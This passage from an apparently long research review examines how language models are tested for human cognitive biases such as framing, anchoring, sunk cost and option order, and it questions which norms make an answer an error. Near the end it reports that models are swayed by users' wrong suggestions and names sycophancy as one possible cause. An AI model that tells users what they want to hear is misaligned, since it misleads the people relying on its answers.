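An effect can replicate in people, matter at work and appear in a language model without being a mistake. Knipper and colleagues' criteria do not require the biased answer to break an agreed norm. This omission matters because they classify answers as biased "independent of the correctness of the answer", so a model can lose points for a correct answer.

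### Stronger and weaker norms

Some norms are much harder to reject than others. The table starts with the strongest.

| Norm | Example of an error | How someone could defend the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and probability | Judging "A and B" more probable than A | By showing that the words meant something else |
| Consistency between equivalent descriptions | Choosing differently when only the wording changes | By showing that the wording carried information |
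| Expected value | Taking the option with the lower average payoff | By preferring less risk |
| Convention | Giving an answer that the researchers consider hasty or unfair | By following a different, equally reasonable convention |

Researchers can also compare answers with an established fact, a method that Kahneman and Tversky describe in a passage that Gigerenzer (1991) quotes. But a false answer may come from missing knowledge rather than a bias, so researchers still need a control version of the question.

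### Eight published items

Knipper and colleagues give one example item for each of their eight biases. For each item, the table lists the answer they count as biased and the norm it would have to break to be an error.

| Bias | Answer counted as biased | Norm | Clearly an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Preferring a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one with an 11% mortality rate | Consistency | Yes, if "success" means survival |
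| Availability | Judging driving safer than flying after a friend's story of an emergency landing | Fact | Yes, though ignorance could also explain it |
| Anchoring | Putting Florida's population in the hundreds of thousands after reading about 130,000 travellers | Fact (over 20 million) | Yes, though ignorance could also explain it |
| Overattribution | Rejecting an irritable candidate without asking what is wrong | Convention | Probably, because asking costs so little |
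| Loss aversion | Taking a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average | Expected value | No |
| Representativeness | Taking the smartly dressed person for the therapist and the one in overalls for the electrician | Convention | No |
| Confirmation bias | Asking for flu medicine when the doctor sees possible signs of strep | Convention | No, because the doctor adds that it is too early to tell |
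| Interpretation bias | Taking laughter in a room as a good or bad sign | Convention | Not if the answer is a tentative guess |

The framing item has the clearest error. A mortality rate of 11% means that 89% of patients survive, so a patient who wants to live should choose that surgeon over one whose patients survive 83% of the time, whatever the patient's attitude to risk. The item has a small flaw, because it gives the second surgeon's "success rate" and an operation can fail without killing the patient. Changing this to "survival rate" would fix it.

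### Clothes as evidence

The norm is much weaker in the photographer item, where Knipper and colleagues count "It could be either" as the unbiased answer. Benjamin is dressed casually and James formally, and their clothes can be good evidence, as with the electrician and the therapist.

Suppose that each man is equally likely to be a photographer or an accountant. Suppose also that 60% of photographers and 20% of accountants dress casually, and the rest dress formally. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Benjamin is a photographer is

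(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30/0.40 = 75%

The same calculation gives 33% for James. Either man could be a photographer, but the question was which one is more likely to be, and that is Benjamin. If only 1% of such men were photographers, the figures would fall to about 3% for Benjamin and 0.5% for James, and Benjamin would still be the better answer. "Either" is the best answer only if casual clothes are equally common in both jobs.

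A company may still want a model that refuses to guess people's jobs from their clothes, but for fairness rather than accuracy. A model could also exaggerate how much clothes reveal. The item cannot detect this, because the model has to say only who is more likely, not how much more likely.

Adding figures would give the item an exact correct answer. Suppose a prompt describes 10 photographers and 90 accountants, and says that 60% of the photographers and 20% of the accountants dress casually. Six photographers and 18 accountants dress casually, so a casually dressed person has a 6 in 24, or 25%, chance of being a photographer. A model that answers 75% has taken into account how each group dresses but ignored the groups' sizes.

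Even Gigerenzer, a leading critic of research on biases, accepts Bayes' rule in problems like this. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he reports that when given probabilities, only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance that a woman with a positive scan had breast cancer. After they learned to turn the probabilities into counts of patients, 87% could. He accepts that the wrong answers were errors, but disputes that such errors are permanent.

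### A sure 100 coins

The loss-aversion item offers a sure 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth more on average, but ordinary risk aversion can justify the sure option.

Suppose a player has 60 coins, and each doubling of her coins is worth the same to her, so that extra coins matter less the more she has. The sure option leaves her with 160 coins. The gamble leaves her with 260 or 10. On her scale, the value of the gamble is

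0.8 × log₂(260) + 0.2 × log₂(10) = 7.08

The gamble is worth as much to her as a certain total of about 136 coins, so she is right to prefer the sure option, which leaves her with 160. If she started with 1,000 coins, the gamble would be worth as much as a certain 1,145 and the sure option would leave her with 1,100, so she should gamble. The item leaves out how many coins the player already has.

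The case for maximising expected value is much stronger when someone makes the same kind of bet many times. Over 100 rounds, the gamble would almost certainly earn more than the sure option. A prompt could therefore put the model in charge of a company's many small bets and ask it to maximise their total return.

That change would still not separate loss aversion from a general dislike of risk. Two versions with the same final outcomes would do so:

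- The player has 60 coins and chooses between a sure gain of 100 and an 80% chance of winning 200 with a 20% chance of losing 50.
- The player has 10 coins and chooses between a sure gain of 150 and an 80% chance of winning 250 with a 20% chance of winning nothing.

In both versions, the player chooses between ending with 160 coins for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of ending with 260 and a 20% chance of ending with 10. Only the first version describes a loss. A model that gambles in the second version but not in the first is inconsistent, whatever its attitude to risk.

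### What does "probable" mean?

Psychologists have argued for decades even about the strongest kind of norm, such as the conjunction rule. Under that rule, most people's answers to the Linda problem seem clearly wrong. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, objects for two reasons to judging the answers this way. First, some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events, and Linda's job is a single fact. Second, the rule doesn't depend on what the words mean in context. The dictionary meanings of "probable" include "plausible", and a story in which Linda is a feminist bank teller may well be more plausible than one in which she is just a bank teller.

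Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, tested whether people understand "probability" in its mathematical sense. They gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained "probability" as if to someone who did not know the word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Of the 15 students who broke the rule, 12 gave no mathematical explanation.

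Hertwig and Gigerenzer think this happens because listeners expect a speaker's information to be relevant. Nobody needs Linda's life story to apply the conjunction rule, so people assume the question is about something else. If so, giving people another use for the story first should reduce the errors. When students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, the share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who also thought aloud, it fell from 82% to 27%. When the researchers asked another 20 students how many women like Linda would fit each description, nobody broke the rule.

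Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, call Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism" and consider it far too permissive. By that standard, someone who gave a probability of 99% both to an event and to its opposite would not be making an error. They also point out that the conjunction rule doesn't depend on a theory of probability, because whenever Linda is a feminist bank teller, she is also a bank teller.

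They then ran an experiment without the word "probable", asking students to imagine 1,000 women who fitted Linda's description. One group estimated how many were bank tellers, and its median answer was in the range 13 to 20. Another group estimated how many were "bank tellers and active feminists", and its median answer was "more than 50". Most students who estimated both numbers obeyed the rule.

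Gigerenzer argues that different answers from two groups do not violate consistency, because no single person gave both answers. Kahneman and Tversky compare this objection to rejecting a drug trial because no patient took both drugs. The objection is even weaker for language models, since the same model can answer both questions in separate requests.

### A joint experiment

Ralph Hertwig had another explanation for the result with 1,000 women. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean both groups added together, just as "friends and colleagues" can. He and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter in joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the results. Each group of students judged how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The table gives the average estimates.

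| Description | With one other category | With no other category | With five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Hertwig had proposed "and are" because it should prevent people from adding the groups together. When students had no other category to judge, the effect disappeared for both "and are" and "who are", as he had predicted. When they also judged other categories, such as teachers, the effect returned. The double meaning of "and" therefore cannot explain all the errors, but how the question is presented makes a large difference. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed at the end.

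The safest wording for testing a language model avoids both disputed words. The team asks the model how many of 100 women are bank tellers and, in a separate request, how many are "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Since the other categories mattered so much, the team should run the test with and without them.

The objection about single events doesn't affect most other biases, including anchoring. Kahneman and Tversky count only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article as involving the probability of a unique event, while Gigerenzer counts five of thirteen.

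### When the wording carries information

Gigerenzer makes a different objection to tests of framing, which is that two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different things. In one experiment, people poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one and then had to pick up the "half empty" glass. Most chose the one that had been full. In another experiment, when few patients would survive without an operation, 80 to 94% of speakers described the operation by its survival rate. A patient who hears "90% survive" can therefore reasonably take it as a recommendation.

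He explains the disease problem in a similar way. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so some people take it to mean at least 200. When researchers added that 400 would not be saved, the effect disappeared in several studies. This is good evidence that the missing information matters, but the longer version includes the losses as well as the gains, so it may have weakened the frame while removing the ambiguity.

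A language model learns from text in which people choose their words for a reason, so it too may treat the choice of wording as a hint. A tester can rule out the hint by stating in the prompt that software picked the survival rate or the mortality rate at random. If the answer still changes with the wording, the model is inconsistent.

Inconsistency does not always do harm. Gigerenzer cites a review of more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A). None of the studies showed that anyone could repeatedly take money from such a person. He adds that this lack of evidence does not prove there is no harm. The risk is easy to see with a model, because whoever writes the prompt can try different wordings until one produces the answer they want.

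### When following the anchor is right

Anchoring is an error only if the anchor is uninformative. Suppose a model has its own rough estimate of a quantity and then reads a number from someone who may know more. If the two have independent errors, the most accurate combination is

best estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own estimate, where w = V / (V + E)

V is the variance (the average squared error) of the model's own estimate, and E is the variance of the anchor. If the model's estimate is typically off by 100 units and the anchor by 20, then w = 10,000/10,400, or 0.96, and the model should nearly repeat the anchor. If its own estimate is typically off by only 1 unit, w is 0.002 and the model should ignore the anchor.

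In PsyAgentBench, gpt-oss-120B behaved much like this. It nearly repeated the anchor for invented quantities and ignored it for familiar ones. A perfectly rational model could have produced both results. The shift toward the anchor is an error only if the prompt establishes that the number is random, as the wheel of fortune did in the experiment on people. The best value of w, the weight on the anchor, is then zero, however little the model knows about the quantity.

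### When researchers use the wrong norm

Researchers can also get the norm itself wrong. People tend to think a fair coin is more likely to produce heads-heads-tails than heads-heads-heads. Psychologists called this a fallacy because each sequence has a 1 in 8 chance in three flips. But Gigerenzer points out that in four flips, heads-heads-tails appears somewhere in 4 of the 16 possible sequences and heads-heads-heads in only 3. So an item that does not give the number of flips has no single correct answer. The gambler's fallacy, believing that tails is more likely after a run of heads, is still an error, since the chance of tails after three heads is 50%.

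The norm for overconfidence is clear, but the choice of questions can create an apparent bias. Many people wrongly think Rome is further south than New York, because warmer cities are usually further south. This sensible rule fails on a test full of exceptions. Gigerenzer cites an analysis of 130 studies that found average confidence exceeded accuracy when researchers had selected the questions, but hardly at all when the questions were representative of their subject.

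Kahneman and Tversky had earlier cited studies that found substantial overconfidence even on randomly chosen questions, when these were somewhat harder. They also explain that the norm matters in practice, because a patient whose surgeon is 99% confident would be right to feel misled if such predictions came true only 75% of the time. A team testing a medical model should therefore randomly sample cases from the work the model will do, and compare its confidence with its accuracy on them.

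### Remove the doubtful effects or rename them?

Some researchers would keep only effects that break an exact norm, so a high score would mean that a model makes mistakes. Their position follows from what Gigerenzer calls the "bias bias", the tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error or "no verifiable error at all". Applied strictly to Knipper and colleagues' examples, this rule would leave little more than framing, availability and anchoring. More effects would qualify if the items were rewritten. Loss aversion and representativeness can both have exact norms, as the versions with equal outcomes and stated group sizes show. It is harder to see how to write an exact norm for the item about laughter in the room.

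The alternative is to keep the doubtful effects but report them as sensitivities instead of errors. Kahneman and Tversky argue that violations of the conjunction rule need an explanation "whether or not" they count as errors, and Gigerenzer welcomed their change of wording from conjunction "fallacy" to conjunction "effect". A company should know if mentioning a possible loss cuts the share of a model's answers that favour an investment from 70% to 40%, even if both answers are defensible.

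Lower sensitivity is not always better. A model that ignored all evidence about Benjamin would get a perfect bias resistance score on that item, while a model that used the evidence correctly would score worse. Sensitivities can therefore describe how a model behaves, but a ranking of models by bias should include only items whose biased answer is clearly wrong.

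## Do biases chosen this way appear in current models?

If experiments on people were a good guide to language models, an effect that people reliably show would usually appear in models too, and in the same direction. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested this with six models. They gave each model real people's earlier survey answers and asked it to answer further questions as those people would. They checked for 16 effects that researchers had measured in the same group.

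The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects, and 7 on average. In many of the other tests, they gave the textbook answer. For example, about 45% of people refuse a vaccine in a scenario that tests omission bias, but five of the models refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. The prompts asked for particular people's answers, so the models might show even fewer of these effects in ordinary use.

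Familiar questions explain some of the misses. The anchoring item was about the number of African countries, and three of the models gave the correct figure, 54, in at least 93% of cases. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a quantity it has to estimate.

### Classic tests and adapted ones

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found that recent models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported on classic cognitive tests. They tested models from eight developers, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. On famous probability puzzles, the models were almost always right, with one exception. When the researchers retold the puzzles as different stories, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. The true drop may be larger, because some models recognised the original puzzle behind the new story.

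One of the disguised puzzles also reversed the correct answer. In the original, the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that hides a sheep. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, which hides the car two times out of three.

In the new version, the contestant wants one particular sheep, the "golden" one, and the host cannot tell it from the ordinary sheep. The host picks at random among the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and the ordinary sheep appears. The contestant's first choice had three equally likely outcomes:

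- It was the golden sheep. The host could open only the door with the ordinary sheep.
- It was the ordinary sheep. The host would have had to show the golden sheep, so this did not happen.
- It was the car. The host would have shown the ordinary sheep half the time.

The probability that the first door hides the golden sheep is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models still answered "switch", apparently because they had learned that answer from the famous puzzle that this one superficially resembles.

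*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast in Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. Jev returns a choice or a score, with probabilities, for other software to use, and does not write text. The researchers asked it which was more probable: that a person had a certain job, or that the person had that job and also belonged to an activist group. Jev answered the classic version of this item correctly all 500 times and an adapted version wrongly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95% in those wrong answers.

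Those 1,000 answers come from only two items, so an oddity in the adapted wording could have caused the contrast. The researchers wrote 30 more scenarios that varied in subject, wording and language, and collected 500 answers to each. Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54% of these answers. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. On two others, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the order of the options changed. The human record was a fair guide here, since the fallacy is very dependable in people, but a team that used only the classic item would have missed it in Jev.

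Some of Jev's reactions also did not show in its choices. Imperatrice and colleagues compared how much the probabilities behind Jev's answers changed with how often the chosen answer changed.

| Test | Change in the chosen answer | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, classic version: losses instead of gains | Risky option chosen in 3% of answers instead of 0% | Risky option up 34 points |
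| Framing, adapted version | None | Risky option down 11 points |
| Sunk cost, classic version: money already spent | None | Investing up 5 to 6 points |
| Sunk cost, adapted version | None | Investing up 9 points |

Whether this matters depends on how a company uses the model. Suppose its software handles a customer's request automatically when Jev gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes the request to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though Jev's preferred answer stays the same.

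The researchers tested anchoring with a number that was clearly irrelevant. Jev read the sum of two tossed dice, then read about a shoplifting case and recommended a prison term. Its average recommendation was 6.25 months after a sum of 3 and 6.55 months after a sum of 9. In the experiment on legal professionals that inspired this test, the averages for the same sums were 5.28 and 7.81 months. The higher sum therefore raised Jev's average too, but by only about an eighth as much as it raised the professionals' average.

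### Six biases and their directions

A model can fail to show a human bias by ignoring the irrelevant feature that sways people, or by reacting to it in the opposite way. Kraishan's signed bias scores distinguish the two. The study used thirty of Malberg and colleagues' items, five for each of six biases, and seven models from four developers. With ten answers to each version and several limits on how long the models could reason, it needed 12,350 requests.

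| Bias | Average signed score | 95% interval | Models with this sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | 7 of 7 | Human direction |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 7 of 7 | Reversed |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | 7 of 7 | Uncertain |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 7 of 7 | Uncertain |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 7 of 7 | Uncertain |
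| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | 6 of 7 | Absent |

The anchoring score is equivalent to a change of about 16 percentage points in the share of a budget. The framing score is equivalent to two points on a seven-point scale, but in the wrong direction, so a model with that score would rate the same record more favourably when an item described it by its failures instead of its successes.

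Only the results for anchoring and framing passed a test that treats the five items as the independent observations and corrects for there being six such tests. Loss aversion has the largest average, but its scores vary widely across items. The published figures are consistent with, for example, four items scoring near −0.9 and one near +0.6.

Kraishan notes that a model maximising expected value would produce this reversal. But Malberg and colleagues' design allows gambles that are worth less than the sure amount. If the five items differ in this way, that could explain why their results differ.

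The reversed framing effect is surprising because framing was one of the strongest biases in the human direction when Malberg and colleagues tested older models on the same dataset. Kraishan suggests that training models to give answers people prefer may have overcorrected the bias. Bini and colleagues, by contrast, proposed that training on human feedback had made the preferences of pre-2025 models more like people's. Neither study tested its explanation.

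The reversal could also come from a mistake in the direction factor k, or in the handling of reversed answer scales, which would give every model the same wrong sign. There is no specific evidence of such a mistake, but scoring Malberg and colleagues' original answers with Kraishan's software would be an easy way to check. Until someone does this, or finds the reversal with new items, it is safer to conclude that these models react to framing than that they reliably react backwards. Jev reacted in both directions, depending on the version, and the three DeepSeek models that Zhang and Ma tested did not react.

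### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If biases come from hasty judgement, writing out the reasoning should reduce them. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a version that answers directly. The average absolute score was 0.031 higher for the reasoning models, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Allowing more reasoning did not help either, although the amount of reasoning varied less than planned. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens at the highest limit, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore cannot show what much longer reasoning would do.

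Prompting the models to restate every number before answering did slightly better. Anchoring fell on all five items, but the average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices by 20 models, seems to contradict this. The reasoning models it tested were close to rational and were not affected by the order of the options or by whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. Conversational models were affected by both. Avena and colleagues also found that reasoning generally helped with counterintuitive probability problems.

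The tasks may explain the difference. A model can calculate the answer to a choice between gambles or a probability puzzle, but not to most of Kraishan's management scenarios. No formula gives the right share of a budget to spend on social media, so a model can reason about it at length and still start from the number in the prompt. If this explanation is right, reasoning should remove anchoring once the prompt contains enough figures to work out the answer.

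### Models that search for evidence

Xiao and Yu tested models for three human biases in a task that models now do at work, finding the answer to a question in a collection of documents. They built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents. They invented the names and events, so the models could not rely on memory. Ten models each had a fixed number of steps to search a collection and open documents.

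**Result order.** One question asked who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of search results contained one document supporting the right person, one supporting the wrong person and one irrelevant document. The two versions of the page differed only in which supporting document came first, so any consistent difference in the answers must be due to the order.

When the wrong document came first, the share of answers naming the wrong person rose by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing answers to tell whether its share rose or fell.

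Xiao and Yu also gave the models all the evidence in full at once, so they didn't need to search. The order then made almost no difference in nine of the ten models, and the exception, Qwen3-Next, shifted by only 7.5 points. But the balance of evidence also changed. Three of the five documents in the full set supported the right answer, whereas a searching model had only three steps, enough for one search and two documents, so it often had one source on each side. Order may matter more when the evidence is evenly balanced, whether or not the model has to search for it.

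To test for sunk cost bias, the researchers gave the model a record of ten earlier searches that had led nowhere, then checked whether it switched to a more productive line of search. A long record could reduce switching simply because the model has more text to process, so a second version of the test used ten searches of the same form and nearly the same length, but about neutral documents. A third version had no record.

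Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of trials with no record, 87% with the neutral record and 23.5% with the dead-end record. Having any record therefore accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the record's content accounts for the other 63.5. The dead-end content reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven other models and had no effect on MiniMax M2.5.

To test for confirmation bias, some prompts included a wrong guess from the user, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The table shows how much worse each manipulation made each model's results. A positive number means more wrong answers, less switching or lower accuracy.

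| Model | Wrong document first (points) | Declined to choose in the order test | Dead end instead of neutral record (points) | Wrong suggestion instead of none (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Uncertain | 27% | Not tested | Uncertain |
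| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% | 0.0 | 21.5 |

The low figure for GLM-5 in the first column is misleading. GLM-5 usually replied that the sources conflicted and chose a person in only about 9% of the trials with the wrong document first, so its shift could hardly have been larger than 7.6 points. Replying that the sources conflict is reasonable when there is one source on each side, but it does not mean that GLM-5 ignores order when it does choose.

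Models with similar totals can also fail in different ways. Claude Opus 5 saw the wrong document listed first but opened the right one in 58 trials, and it never gave the wrong person's name in those trials. Its errors came from trials in which it had not opened the right document. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in most trials and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them. Advice to read more sources might help Claude Opus 5 but probably not MiniMax M2.5.

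### Why the sunk-cost results disagree

Depending on the study, language models seem to show the sunk cost effect, its reverse, or neither. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) got very different results from OpenAI's o4-mini by changing its role. They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, in which people put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

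In the first version, o4-mini acted as a financial executive and divided $20 million between two company divisions, one of which had done badly after an earlier investment. The model gave that division an average of $4.65 million when it had made the earlier investment itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. Responsibility slightly reduced the investment, the reverse of Staw's result. When o4-mini advised another executive who wanted to put more money into the failing division, it never supported the plan.

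In another version, two copies of the model discussed the decision first. Barkett and colleagues report that the copies escalated in 99.2% of cases when they were equals, and in 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. These figures need checking, because the paper gives the same numbers, 0.992 and 0.462, for the average share of the money that went to one particular division. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average share should be about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487. The study also had no version in which the two copies had inherited the investment from someone else, so the result cannot show that past commitment caused the escalation.

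The last version gave the model a personal stake by casting it as a vice-president who had championed the failing division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and had a divorce and a child's tuition to pay for. The model put an average of 69% of a $50 million budget into that division. This is a lot for a failing business, but the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to spend it. A control version with the same options but no history of championing the division would show how much of the 69% was due to commitment.

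The table puts these results beside the others.

| Study | What the model had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bose | Whether to continue a project with clearly poor prospects | No effect |
| Barkett and colleagues | How to divide money between two divisions, acting alone | Slightly reversed |
| Barkett and colleagues | The same kind of decision, with a partner or a personal stake | Large investments, but no suitable control |
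| Kraishan | What to do in five management scenarios | Slightly reversed in all seven models, but uncertain |
| Zhang and Ma | What a particular person would do | Reversed in five of six models |
| Imperatrice and colleagues | Whether to invest, with or without earlier spending | Same choice, but a higher probability of investing |
| Xiao and Yu | Where to search next after a dead end | Less switching in eight of nine models |

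The results are less contradictory than they look. In the first five rows, which cover decisions mostly about money, the studies with a proper control found little or no human-like effect. Prompts for such decisions usually include the facts that should decide the answer, such as a division's poor results, and models seem to use them.

Imperatrice and colleagues could measure Jev's probability of investing as well as its choice. Earlier spending raised that probability by 5 to 9 percentage points, but it stayed below 10%, so the choice never changed. Studies that record only choices could miss an effect of this size. The same increase might change the answer in a decision where both options were almost equally likely.

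The effect Xiao and Yu found may not be sunk cost in the usual sense. They also described the same unsuccessful searches either as the model's own work or as a previous assistant's notes, and found no reliable difference in switching. In Staw's experiment, by contrast, personal responsibility made people persist. A simpler explanation is that the model picks up names from the earlier searches and searches for them again, regardless of who did the work.

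One way to test this would be to add a sentence to the record saying that the current line of search has failed. If the model then switched as often as it does after a neutral record, it probably hadn't noticed the failure without that sentence. If it persisted anyway, commitment would be a better explanation.

Which biases a team should test depends on how the model will be used. A model that evaluates investments is unlikely to need many sunk-cost items, but one that works through long tasks needs a test of whether it can abandon a bad approach, even if psychologists would not call a failure to do so sunk cost.

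### Is the human catalogue the wrong checklist?

Kraishan concludes that the usual list of human biases is "the wrong checklist" for judging models, at least where models reliably show the opposite of the human effect. A reviewer who asks whether such a model reacts to framing as people do would answer no and approve it, even though its answers may depend on the wording as much as a person's do.

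This is a good objection to one-sided scoring. Knipper and colleagues' bias resistance score counts only answers in the human direction as biased, so a model that overreacts in the other direction can get a perfect score. But the evidence for a reliable reversal comes from one bias and five items. Those items also came from the catalogue of human biases. Kraishan found the sensitivity to framing by using a paradigm designed for people and allowing the score to be negative.

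*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) defends human tests on similar grounds, arguing that the same method of measurement can be useful even though the causes of a bias may differ between people and models. A human paradigm identifies a feature that should not affect the answer and a way to vary only that feature. Both remain useful even if psychologists' prediction about the direction of the bias is wrong.

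Evidence from people is a weaker basis for predicting which biases models will show. Anchoring is among the most dependable effects in people, and it appeared in Kraishan's seven models and in Jev. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found it in simulated price negotiations, where a seller's opening figure influenced the result. But framing and omission bias, which are also well established in people, were often weak, absent or reversed in models. A team therefore still needs to test models for a bias even when the human evidence for it is strong.

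A team also cannot assume that a result from one setting will hold in another. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found much larger framing effects in military scenarios than in otherwise similar civilian ones. A model that passes a framing test about a marketing campaign might therefore fail one about a military operation.

In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep et al. (2026) gave leading models an experiment, previously run on people, that tests how small features of a display, such as a default option or highlighted information, influence choices. The models' behaviour often differed greatly from people's, and some models paid far too much for extra information. The researchers would have missed this overpayment if they had recorded only whether the models followed the default.

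The catalogue of human biases is therefore most useful as a source of experiments to adapt. A team should score each experiment in both directions, write new content for it and set it in the kind of task the model will do. Xiao and Yu, for example, kept the logic of the human experiments but replaced the wheel of fortune and the theatre tickets with search results and work records.

### Errors that human lists leave out

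Even with these changes, a list that starts from human biases can miss errors that are especially common in models, such as sensitivity to the order of the options and agreement with the user. Huang and colleagues already include both in the same benchmark as anchoring and sunk cost, and *Machine Psychometrics* proposes adding deference to authority and giving in to pressure from users.

The case for a shared list is that a wrong decision does the same harm whether or not people make the same mistake. The norm against option-order effects is also stronger than the norms behind several of the usual biases, because reordering the same options should not change the answer, whatever one believes about risk or the meaning of "probable".

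The order in which options are listed can have a large effect on results. Zero-risk bias is the preference for eliminating one risk completely even when another option would prevent more harm. In an adapted test of this bias, Jev chose the better option in 99.6% of answers when that option came second and 65.6% when it came first. A team that used only one order could have reported either almost no bias or a substantial one, depending on the order.

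However, other tests suggest that the order of answer options hardly matters for some models. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that when the order changed, Gemma 4 31B, a recent Google model, changed its answer on at most 2.4% of the items, while Laya, a decision model, changed its answer on up to 31.7%. Gemma answered about 97% or more of these items correctly, so most of them were probably easy for it.

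The order of the options matters most when a choice is close. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), position influenced models mainly when the two options had nearly the same value. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a study by Tamba, who could detect the bias only on tests where a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. A model that ignores order on easy questions may still be sensitive to it on the judgement calls that bias tests use.

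Averages can also hide the problem. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined how often a model chose "unknown" in questions about social groups. Using one fixed option order misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the items switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when the options were reordered. Most of the switches cancelled out, just as positive and negative bias scores do. Teams should therefore run every item in more than one order and report how many answers change, even if they mainly want to test for human biases.

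Agreement with the user is hard to separate from human biases such as confirmation bias. In Xiao and Yu's study, wrong suggestions from the user reduced accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six of nine models. Xiao and Yu accept that the cause could be confirmation bias, trust in the user, or sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. When the models had to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy did not fall reliably in any model. This suggests that the user's opinion does more harm than having a hypothesis, but the comparison is imperfect because the models' own hypotheses were not always wrong.

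Avena and colleagues added wrong answers to their counterintuitive problems, presented as a user's opinion. Accuracy fell by 11% when the wrong answer appeared alone, by 7% when it came with a faulty argument written by the researchers, and by 34% when it came with an argument from another model that had got the problem wrong. Every model was affected, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. Being misled in this way is a particular risk when one model checks another's work.

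A user's biased reasoning is less likely to mislead a model than a wrong answer the user states. Weerasekara and colleagues put nine human biases into users' messages and found no sign that a model picked up the specific bias in the message. For example, a message that showed loss aversion did not make the model especially loss-averse. The models they tested date from 2024, but the result suggests that tests of agreement should include a definite claim from the user, not just a biased tone.

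The norm is less clear for agreement than for option order, because users are often right. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a correct suggestion raised GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 43.5. If users are right with probability p, the average effect of their suggestions is

30.5 × p − 43.5 × (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 59%. Luna would therefore do better with suggestions from users who are right 80% of the time than with none, and worse with suggestions from users who are right half the time. A test that contains only wrong suggestions would favour a model that ignores its users altogether. Including correct suggestions as well would show whether the model can tell the difference by checking the evidence.

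## How much does the choice of biases change the result?

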